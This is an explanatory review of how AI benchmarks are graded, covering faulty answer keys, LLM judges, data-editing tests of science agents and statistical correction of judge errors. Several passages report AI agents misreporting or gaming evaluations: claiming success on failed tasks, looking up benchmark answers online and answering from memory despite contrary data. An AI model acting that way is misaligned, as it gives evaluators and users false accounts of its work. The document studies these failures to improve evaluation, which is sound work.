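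Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer key. Some corrected only the worked solution, which graders never use, and others fixed broken notation in the question. Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types, with five for questions, ten for worked solutions and four for answers. In every subject, the most common answer fault was an incorrect answer, which accounted for 97% of answer faults in biology and medicine, 89% in mathematics and 71% in chemistry. In computer science, 95% of the faults in questions were errors of notation or terminology.

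One medical item describes a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key gave the site of the damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The revised key gives the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

A computing example is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes words and a larger target model accepts each one with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where the two Ps are the models' probabilities for the word. The question asks for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because hardware rounds slightly differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the formula. An engineer who has measured the rate on a real machine might prefer the original.

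Zhai and colleagues then ran models on the text-only questions in both versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer had changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
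| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

We can use these scores to estimate how many items had a fault that affected grading. For most of the models, the gain on all items is about 26% of the gain on the changed items, so the changed items must make up about 26% of the text-only exam.

The order of the models stayed the same, but some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 was 7.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original exam and 4.9 points behind on the revised one. Gemini had matched more of the original answers on the faulty items, perhaps because it shared more of the key's mistakes or was better at guessing the intended meaning of badly worded questions.

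The repaired items were surprisingly easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on them, which implies a score of only about 24% on the rest. The organisers' selection process could explain this, since a question with a wrong key didn't have to be hard to be included. Language models also helped propose the repaired answers, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The unchanged part of the exam also includes the uncertain items, some of which probably still have wrong keys.

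Wrong keys also distort measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The exam asks each model how sure it is, so a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. Models also became 2 to 11 percentage points more confident when the team fixed a faulty question, so unusually low confidence could help evaluators find such questions.

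The estimates of how much of the exam is faulty differ partly because they count different things.

| Source | Questions | Share | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---:|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | 29% | Answer conflicts with published evidence |
| Scale Labs | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | Experts disagree with the answer |
| Scale Labs | Whole exam | 15.4% | Experts disagree with the answer |
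| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | About 26% | Question or answer needed a change |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% | Answer incorrect or unphysical |

### Where scores stand now

The best model in the exam's original paper, from January 2025, scored about 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

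Wrong keys matter much more at this score than they did at 8%. If the disputed 15.4% of answers are all wrong, a perfect solver would score 84.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 is about ten points below the maximum instead of 26. If FutureHouse's 29% applied to the whole exam, a perfect solver would score 71%, and the model could have scored higher than that only by matching some of the wrong keys. Tools make such matches easier, because a search can turn up the same misleading source that the question's writer used.

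The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from the original exam to this set in October. Under the rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets one attempt per question without tools, and a language model compares its answer with the key. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. These scores can't be compared with the 74.2%, because the questions, the models and the access to tools all differ.

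The top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 78% on the reasoning questions. On the knowledge questions, they scored 58% and 50% respectively. The lower scores are not surprising, because a model without a search tool has to recall obscure facts from training. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since a reviewer can check a calculation by reworking it but is unlikely to spot a wrong fact without looking it up.

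### Right answers with a false step

A correct answer key lets a grader check only the final answer. Yeadon and colleagues studied how often models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and whether other models detect the errors. After dropping unsuitable questions, they kept 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and corrected the key for 14 of them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

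Each solution received two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first step, if any, that contained a false claim. Leaving out a proof didn't count as an error, nor did trying an approach and abandoning it, but a false statement made during the abandoned attempt did. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all the solutions, GPT-5.5 challenged its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's own labels. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

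There were 130 solutions with a right answer and no false step, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer and a false step. So about 16% of the right answers came with an error in the working.

Most of these 24 errors were harmless. In eight cases, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it before the end. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were arithmetic or algebra slips too small to affect the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

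One of the two questions was about a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the answer was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that the amplitude of the resonance falls and answered "down", although the question was about the frequency. The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right.

The other question was how many values in a certain energy spectrum lie below 14. The model's solution wrongly treated the values above zero as identical pairs, and counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The two values in that pair are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the answer was right.

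The number 24 is uncertain because people find it hard to agree on where reasoning goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested this agreement with six raters and 18 solutions, and later compared the physicists' labels with those from the two language models.

| What they had to agree on | Pairs of human raters | Physicists and language models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
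| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first false one | 43.4% | 51.4% |

The lead author had to decide the label in 16 of the 24 cases. The people and models who labelled the solutions also knew the reference answer, so they may have read solutions with right answers less critically and missed some errors.

### Judges that check the reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight language models to find errors in the solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. The reference raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796.

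A trivial rule does better than this, even though the improvement in checking reasoning looks large. Suppose a program checks only the final answer and flags every solution where it differs from the reference. It catches all 83 wrong answers but none of the 24 hidden errors, so it catches 78% of the faulty solutions. It also passes all 130 clean ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

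The judges seem to have relied on much the same comparison. When they had the reference, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. For solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share they flagged fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. There is no sign that the reference helped them find these false steps, even though the prompt warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

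A further experiment tested this directly with seven of the judges. Yeadon and colleagues gave them solutions with wrong answers and told them that the wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true reference, and 39 points lower than when they had no reference. In 177 cases, a judge with no reference had found the exact false step. Judges passed only two of these solutions when given the true reference, but passed 98 when given the false one.

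Conversely, the judges flagged error-free solutions far more often when given a false reference answer. In 83% of the additional flagged cases, they blamed a correct step in the middle of the reasoning.

Stronger judges were not more reliable when the reference was wrong. Claude Fable 5 was the best judge without a reference, but the share of wrong-answer solutions it flagged fell from 83% to 19% when the false reference matched the solution's answer. *Judging Against the Reference* reports the opposite failure, in which weaker judges often ignored a false reference. A judge should follow the key if its task is only to compare answers with it, but following a wrong key makes the judge worse at checking reasoning. Of these 99 physics keys, 16 were wrong.

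### Grading the steps or only the result

Grading the reasoning as well as the answer lowers the score by an amount that depends on which errors count. Of the three models' 237 solutions, 65% reached the right answer. The score falls to 55% if any false step counts as failure, and to 64% if a solution fails only when its errors leave the answer without a valid argument.

Grading the steps matters most when the answer has few possible values, such as "up" or "down" or a small whole number, because a faulty argument can easily reach the right one. It also matters more when someone will reuse the argument. A scientist who adopted the claim about identical pairs could get the next calculation wrong, even though the count was right. Reading the steps can also expose a wrong answer key, since a sound derivation that ends in a "wrong" answer is a reason to check the key.

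However, the raters agreed on the final answer 93% of the time but on the first false step only 43% of the time, so a score based on steps would depend much more on who did the marking. Language models can't yet mark steps reliably either. Without a reference, Claude Fable 5 missed 27% of the faulty solutions, and three of the eight judges had a balanced accuracy below 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5. Strict marking of steps would also penalize a model for writing down a mistake and then correcting it, which might lead developers to train models that hide their mistakes. Earlier research also found that the steps a model writes may not be the process that produced its answer.

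For a benchmark with thousands of questions, grading the result is therefore usually better, provided that the questions make lucky answers unlikely. The question about the energy spectrum could have asked for the two values instead of how many lie below 14. A model that wrongly treated them as identical would then have given the same number twice, and a grader with a tight enough tolerance would have caught the error without checking the steps.

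## Grading agents that produce code, data files and reports

An agent that analyses data may produce a program, a table of results, a figure and a long report, and each can take many acceptable forms. Two competent analysts may have good reasons to clean the same data differently and fit different models. An agent may also do nine steps well and the tenth badly, which a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't show. The agent usually describes its own work, so a grader that reads the description has to decide how far to trust it.

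*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of how food-delivery workload changes in extreme heat. The statistical model uses a logarithmic scale, so the analyst has to convert its estimate x to a percentage with the formula 100(eˣ − 1). An estimate of 0.1655 becomes an increase of 18.0%, and the ends of its confidence interval, 0.119 and 0.212, become 12.6% and 23.6%. An agent can give the correct increase and interval in its report but convert only the estimate in its results file and figure, leaving the interval there as 0.119 to 0.212. A grader that checks the results file would reject this work, even though it would pass if graded on the report alone.

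### Tests, tolerances and rubrics

ScienceAgentBench has 102 tasks from 44 published papers. For each task, the agent writes a program that analyses or plots data, and the evaluators run the program and test its output. Any method that produces the right output passes, but the tests catch only the mistakes that the test writers anticipated. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models across nine agent benchmarks, including this one. GPT-5 passed 30% of the ScienceAgentBench tasks, and o4-mini passed 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The gap is about three tasks, which could easily be chance, and newer models have since replaced both.

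GeneBench-Pro is a set of 129 problems in genetics and related fields whose answers are numbers. Each problem comes with a synthetic dataset generated from known values, so the true answer is known, which is rarely possible with real data. An answer passes only if every quantity in it falls within the problem's tolerance. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran each agent three times on each of four problems. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of its 12 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none. These scores don't show how close the failed answers were. On one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference in the strength of DNA loops as 1.87 when the true value was 2.40, and it received a zero, the same score as an agent that never opened the data.

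A judge can use a rubric, or list of criteria, to give partial credit for work like this. In *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a judge applies rubrics to 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts proposed 647 tasks, and only these 98 passed the checks.

One task gives the agent measurements of ruthenium oxide, a catalyst for splitting water, and five possible explanations of why some forms of it last much longer than others. The agent must choose one and submit a program that generates seven files, including a check of the data, a comparison of the explanations, a figure and a report. Of the rubric's 100 points, 20 are for checking the data, 30 for recalculating particular numbers, and 25 for comparing the explanations and reaching the expected conclusion. One of the numbers is the ratio between the lifetimes of two forms of the catalyst, 549 hours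 and 64.1 seconds, which should be about 30,833.

Much of this rubric doesn't need a judge, since a script could check numbers such as the ratio. The rubric may also allow fewer methods than the instructions, which leave the choice of analyses to the agent. Thirty points depend on particular quantities, and a sound analysis that used others would lose those points unless the task's file of required fields lists them.

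The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, averaged 57.38 points. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code came next with 57.31, and the weakest of the 13 agents scored 22.12. The judge was also GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, so it gave its own work the highest average score. Zhang and colleagues removed the models' names from the records, though a judge might still find its own style easier to follow. In any case, a lead of 0.07 points per task adds up to only seven points over the whole benchmark, too little to separate the two agents. Zhang and colleagues leave further validation of the grader to future work.

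### Scaffolds and cost

Four of the models on SciWorkBench ran in both Claude Code and Codex, with the same tasks and the same judge.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.97 | 32.85 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.42 | 40.82 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.04 | 37.63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.12 | 37.59 |

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the scaffold. GLM-5.3-Flash beats Gemini 3.5 Flash by 25 points in Claude Code but loses to it by 5 in Codex. The best agent also varies by subject. GPT-5.6 Sol leads in biology, Opus 5 in chemistry and materials science, and Qwen3.8-Max in physics.

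Cost varies even more than accuracy. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models in the same scaffold on 233 general agent tasks, some of them scientific. On the text tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.3% at $0.65 per task, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.2% at $0.10, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 77.4% at less than one cent. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, which costs more, lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

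They also had a language model help search the agents' logs for unexpected behaviour. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, to find the answer instead of working it out. Cutting off internet access prevents such lookups, but an agent can also reproduce an answer from its training data.

### Editing the data so that the correct answer changes

Zhang and Li tested whether agents' correct answers depend on the data. They used BAISBench, which has 193 multiple-choice questions based on the conclusions of 41 published studies of single cells. Each question comes with the study's data files. A model gets full credit for choosing exactly the right options and half credit for choosing only some of them and no wrong ones.

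The experiment needed questions that a single statistic could decide, such as which type of cell has the highest average activity of a given gene. Of the 193 questions, 22 qualified. For four of the 22, the original data did not support the answer key:

- The gene ACE2 was equally active in two types of lung cell.
- The gene APOA4 was missing from the files.
- The gene OLIG1 marked a type of brain cell more strongly than BCAN did.
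- The activity of ISG15 fell more than that of IFNG.

An agent that analysed these files correctly could lose the point, while one that remembered the published conclusion would get it. A sample of four out of 22 is too small to estimate how many of the other keys have this problem.

For each of the remaining 18 questions, Zhang and Li made three new versions of the data. The neutral version put the cells and genes in a different order and gave them new identifiers, which should not affect the answer. The second version removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed the evidence so that a different option became correct. Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic that determines the answer on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files in one standard format, because during development an agent had detected an edit from a file name left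 inside a compressed file.

One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li removed the evidence in one version of the files by deleting PECAM1, and reversed it in another by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. The agents answered PECAM1 in all 16 runs with the original data and in all 16 after the deletion. In only three of the runs after the deletion did the agent report that the data were insufficient to answer the question. After the swap, the agents switched to PAX7 in five runs.

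Each agent started every run from scratch, without web access. The table gives the results over all 18 questions as percentages. Biomni is a biomedical agent, here running on Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Correct with original data | Correct without data | Credit after evidence removed | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
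| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | – | 72 | 67 | 39 |

Evidence-grounded accuracy, the last column, counts a correct answer only if the agent also responded to both edits. It had to change its answer or say that the data were inconclusive when the evidence was removed, and choose the new option when the evidence was reversed. Under this measure, the average accuracy of the three Claude models running in Claude Code falls from 95% to 41%. Chance variation doesn't explain the drop, because their answers to the neutral version matched the originals 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on identical data.

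Haiku 4.5 has the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence disappeared but didn't say that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires agents to report the missing evidence, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

In 35% of the runs with the evidence removed, the Claude models reported that the data were not enough to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they chose the original answer anyway, because the question required a choice and the other options were easy to rule out.

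The models' prior knowledge of the genes explains much of their failure to follow reversed evidence. In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the question. The Claude models' accuracy without data then fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data hardly changed. The models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. This suggests they could do the analysis, but familiar gene names often led them to answer from memory.

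An agent may have a good reason to keep the old answer. After one reversal, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods, as a careful biologist might. Zhang and Li note, however, that most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically ordinary, the agents followed them only 67% of the time.

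The wording of some questions is also a problem. The hamstring question asks which gene was used to identify the cells, and editing a file does not change what the original researchers did, so the 41% probably understates how well agents can use data. The 83% that the Claude models scored without any data is harder to dismiss, and it makes a high score on these questions weak evidence of skill in data analysis.

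### How the official score and the judges responded

Zhang and Li also checked whether graders rewarded agents for following the reversed evidence. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a grader separates two kinds of run. AUROC is the probability that a random run of the kind that should score higher outscores a random run of the other kind, counting ties as half.

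Suppose a grader gives two good runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two bad runs 0.6 and 0.2. The good run scores higher in three of the four good-bad pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect grader has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means the grader tends to score bad runs above good ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a pass mark, and the proportion of good runs doesn't affect it.

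Here, the good runs were those that followed the reversed evidence. BAISBench's official score had an AUROC of 0.11, because it still used the original key. Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read a shortened record of each run along with the question and the key. Their AUROCs were 0.12 and 0.10, so seeing the analysis made almost no difference.

The judges understandably followed the key, since nobody had told them that the data had changed. But a judge is in the same position on the four excluded questions, where the files don't support the answer keys even though nobody edited the data.

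On GeneBench-Pro, agents showed the opposite behaviour, but their scores did not reflect it. The benchmark's data are synthetic, so agents have little to remember, and their answers changed to match the edits in 53% of runs. Two runs on identical data agreed about as often (47%). When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups in the DNA loop problem, Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87, as it should have, but both values were outside the tolerance and scored zero.

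### Agents that wrongly report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. The main data are 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the system's final state.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false report of success, 44% ended with an admission of failure, and the rest were unclear. The share of false reports ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% or more in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may have discouraged false claims, but the tasks differ in other ways.

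Advani then asked five judges to distinguish false reports from real successes. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. When it could see the message, its AUROC was 0.576. Compared with an admission of failure, a confident closing message raised three judges' ratings of how complete the run was by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome.

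Hiding the language altogether did not solve the problem. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, judges that saw only the commands each agent had sent separated false reports from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.54 at best. They tended to treat a long, complicated series of commands as a sign of success, even if none of the commands had changed anything.

A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer service tasks it had not seen in training. Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72% of the false reports and the best judge only 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the precision figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its test were false reports, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At 45%, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22%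 of the false reports. The AUROC values, 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge, are a better comparison because they don't depend on the proportion of false reports.

None of these tasks is scientific, and Advani leaves open whether scientific agents behave the same way. The judges are also older models. The classifier would need new training examples for science, since its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks.

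In Zhang and Li's experiment, by contrast, the agents' own reports were informative. After a reversal, agents that followed the new evidence reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for those that kept the old answer. The reports may have been more informative partly because the experiment required agents to fill in a field about how well the data supported their answer, instead of relying on a closing message.

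### Planted faults and unsupported scores

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents REFLECT, a test of which faults judges miss. It uses records and reports from agents that search for information and write long answers with sources. A language model inserted one fault into each by changing a single step or passage, and two people confirmed that the fault was present in the changed version and absent from the original. The test contains 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

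The judge scores the original and the faulty version separately and succeeds only if the original scores higher. The table shows the success rates (%) for six of the 14 judges.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
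| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

A judge that gave random scores without ties would succeed about half the time, but success rates can fall far below 50% because a tie counts as a miss. Qwen3-32B's zero almost certainly means that it gave most of the pairs equal scores. The low rates therefore show that judges often fail to notice a single fault in a long record, not that they prefer faulty work.

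GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 faults in the structure of tool use, but only 20 of the 54 faults in which the evidence did not support the agent's use of a tool. This is a serious weakness for grading science, where the evidence behind a statement matters more than the form of the work.

OmniStepBench reports unsupported scores in ordinary grading. A judge, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, gave all or part of the score in 4,096 runs after reading a rubric, the final files and a summary of the agent's actions. Simple rules then flagged 182 positive scores as suspicious, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checked them against the full record. It found no support for 143 of them, or 3.5% of all judged runs. The true number could be higher, because the second judge saw only the flagged scores.

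In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent received credit even though it had repeated itself until it filled its context, the amount of text it can process at once. In another 26, the judge mistook the rubric's answer for the agent's. For example, one agent wrote that a table with two obvious anomalies had none, and the judge praised it for finding the two anomalies listed in the rubric.

In another 20 cases, the agent wrote out a command as text but never ran it. One agent had to name the disease that killed a book's author and save the answer to a file. It gave the right disease inside an imitation of a save command, so the file was never created, but the judge gave it full marks. Small models running on a single graphics card account for 124 of the 143 cases, so these errors would have inflated the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones.

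### Remedies with measured effects

Several of these studies tested ways to improve the grading. The measures differ, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between rows.

| Remedy | What the study measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Telling the judge that matching the key is not enough (Opus 5.5) | AUROC with reversed evidence | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Adding the option "insufficient data" | Credit after evidence removed | 77% | 31% |
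| Second judge with the full record | Average error against experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| Judging single steps (GPT-5.4) | Planted reasoning faults noticed | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Judging single passages (GPT-5.4) | Planted report faults noticed | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Giving the judge the full task specification (Sonnet 4.5) | AUROC for false reports of success | 0.576 | 0.632 |

Under the revised instruction in the first row, the judge had to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support. This worked for GPT-5.6 Sol too, raising its AUROC from 0.10 to 0.73. The option to answer "insufficient data" helped when the evidence was missing but did little for reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer. The Claude models never chose this option with the original data.

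The full execution record seems to help, but *OmniStepBench* changed other things too. The second judge was a different model, saw only suspicious scores, and could only keep a score or cut it to zero. Experts checked 100 runs in this test, and the total error over those runs fell by 4.9 points. Each correction can remove at most one point of error, so the sample must have included at least five corrections, while a random sample of that size would be expected to include 3.5. Zhang and Li's judges also read a record of the agent's work, including statements that evidence was missing, and still followed the key until they received a different instruction.

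Narrower judging helps because a bad step affects its own score more than the score for a long record. But nobody knows in advance which step is faulty, so a judge would have to check them all, which means more work and more chances of a false alarm. Judges that read the whole text were better at noticing some faults, such as shallow reflection and reports that drift off topic. Using separate criteria also had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23.2% to 56.9% in tests on single passages of a report, but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 34.3% to 21.4% in tests on single steps of reasoning.

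A panel of judges would not have helped in Zhang and Li's experiment, because the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.91 and both judges penalised agents for following reversed evidence. Advani combined two different methods, adding a judge's score to the word-frequency classifier's, and the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855.

Rerunning the code gives the grader evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. The SCIRIGOR benchmark has 100 cases from 27 published articles, and the agent must submit a program, numerical results, a figure and a list of claims. The evaluators rerun the program and trace every claim back through the results and the figure to the data. A claim gets the score of the weakest link on its path, so a well-written sentence can't make up for a faulty calculation. Curators approve alternative methods and figures in advance, so an agent can depart from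 the original analysis.

*SCIRIGOR* reports that agents' claims matched their own results 91.8% of the time when those results were faithful to the scientific target, and 91.0% when they were not. Checking only whether a report matches its own tables would therefore give a judge almost no evidence of whether the tables are right. The best of the 11 agents fully supported every required claim in only 18% of cases.

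## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Better instructions and narrower tasks make a judge more accurate, but it will still make mistakes. Evaluators who know how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones can estimate the score a perfect grader would have given. Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

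### How errors change the expected score

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones. The expected score is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Lee and colleagues consider a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If a model is right half the time, its expected score is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. If it is right 90% of the time, its expected score is 0.81 + 0.03, or 84%. A model that gets everything wrong would score 30%, and a perfect model would score 90%. With this judge, scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

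We can rewrite the formula as p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, where J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. If the grader has the same error rates for two models A and B, the term 1 − q₀ cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

p_B − p_A = J(θ_B − θ_A).

In the example J is 0.6, so a true gap of 40 points appears as 24.

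### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Solving the first formula for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. It corrects a reported score of 60% to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 50%.

Evaluators estimate q₁ and q₀ from a calibration set. If the people who grade that set rely on an answer key with errors, those errors will still affect the corrected score.

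The formula can also produce impossible values. With this judge, a reported score of 25% would give a corrected score of −8%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero. But a result far below zero probably means the error rates from the calibration set don't apply to the test answers.

The same idea works for partial credit. The evaluator replaces the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers that deserve a particular grade, and then inverts that table. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids extreme grades, with six grades and 1,000 items. People would have given 250 items a "weak accept". The judge gave it to about 312, and the correction reduced this to about 265. A table for six grades has many more error rates to estimate, so this method needs a larger calibration set.

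### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score is uncertain because the test and the calibration set are both samples. If the test has n answers, and the calibration set has m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J².

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 test answers and accepts 60%, and the calibration set has 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

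| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Choice of test answers | 0.000240 | 24% |
| Specificity, from 100 wrong answers | 0.000525 | 53% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | 0.000225 | 23% |

The terms add up to 0.00099. Dividing by J², which is 0.36, gives a variance of 0.00275 and a standard error of 5.2 points. The simple 95% interval is 50% ± 10 points. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which give an interval from about 39% to 60%. Without correction, the usual formula would give 60% ± 3 points, which is much narrower but misses the true value.

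Grading more test answers would narrow the interval very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even with an unlimited number of test answers, the interval would be ±9 points.

Lee and colleagues simulated tests of this size 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracies. Their corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At all but a few accuracies, the uncorrected interval almost never did.

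Near those accuracies, the correction can make the estimate worse. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 72% with this judge, an error of two points. The corrected estimate would be right on average, but its standard error would be 4.8 points. In 2003, Matthias Greiner made the same point about the Rogan–Gladen formula in work on animal diseases. However, an evaluator has to measure the errors to know that they nearly cancel.

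### Choosing which answers people grade

In the example, the specificity term is the largest, so people should grade more wrong answers than correct ones. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when

m₀/m₁ = [(1 − θ)/θ] × √[q₀(1 − q₀)/(q₁(1 − q₁))].

This ratio is about 1.5 here, so the best split of 200 labels is 121 wrong answers and 79 correct ones. But that narrows the interval only slightly, from ±10.3 points with an equal split to ±10.1. The split matters more for a weak model. If the true accuracy is 10%, an equal split gives ±14.4 points, while 186 wrong answers and 14 correct ones give ±11.4.

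Lee and colleagues use a simpler rule, m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)√κ, where κ is the ratio of the two error rates, (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). They derived it for judges that are nearly always right. In the example it gives 107 wrong answers and 93 correct ones, which is less than ideal but better than equal numbers. Their procedure first collects about ten answers of each kind to roughly estimate the error rates, then works out how to divide the rest.

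This is difficult in practice because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone grades them. To find 121 wrong answers from a model that is right half the time, people would have to grade about 242. They could find wrong answers faster by grading harder questions, but the judge may make different mistakes on those.

### When people alone would do better

If people can grade 200 answers, they could estimate the model's accuracy directly from a random sample of that size. In the example, this would give 50% ± 6.9 points, a narrower margin than the corrected judge's ± 10.3, even though the judge graded another 1,000 answers.

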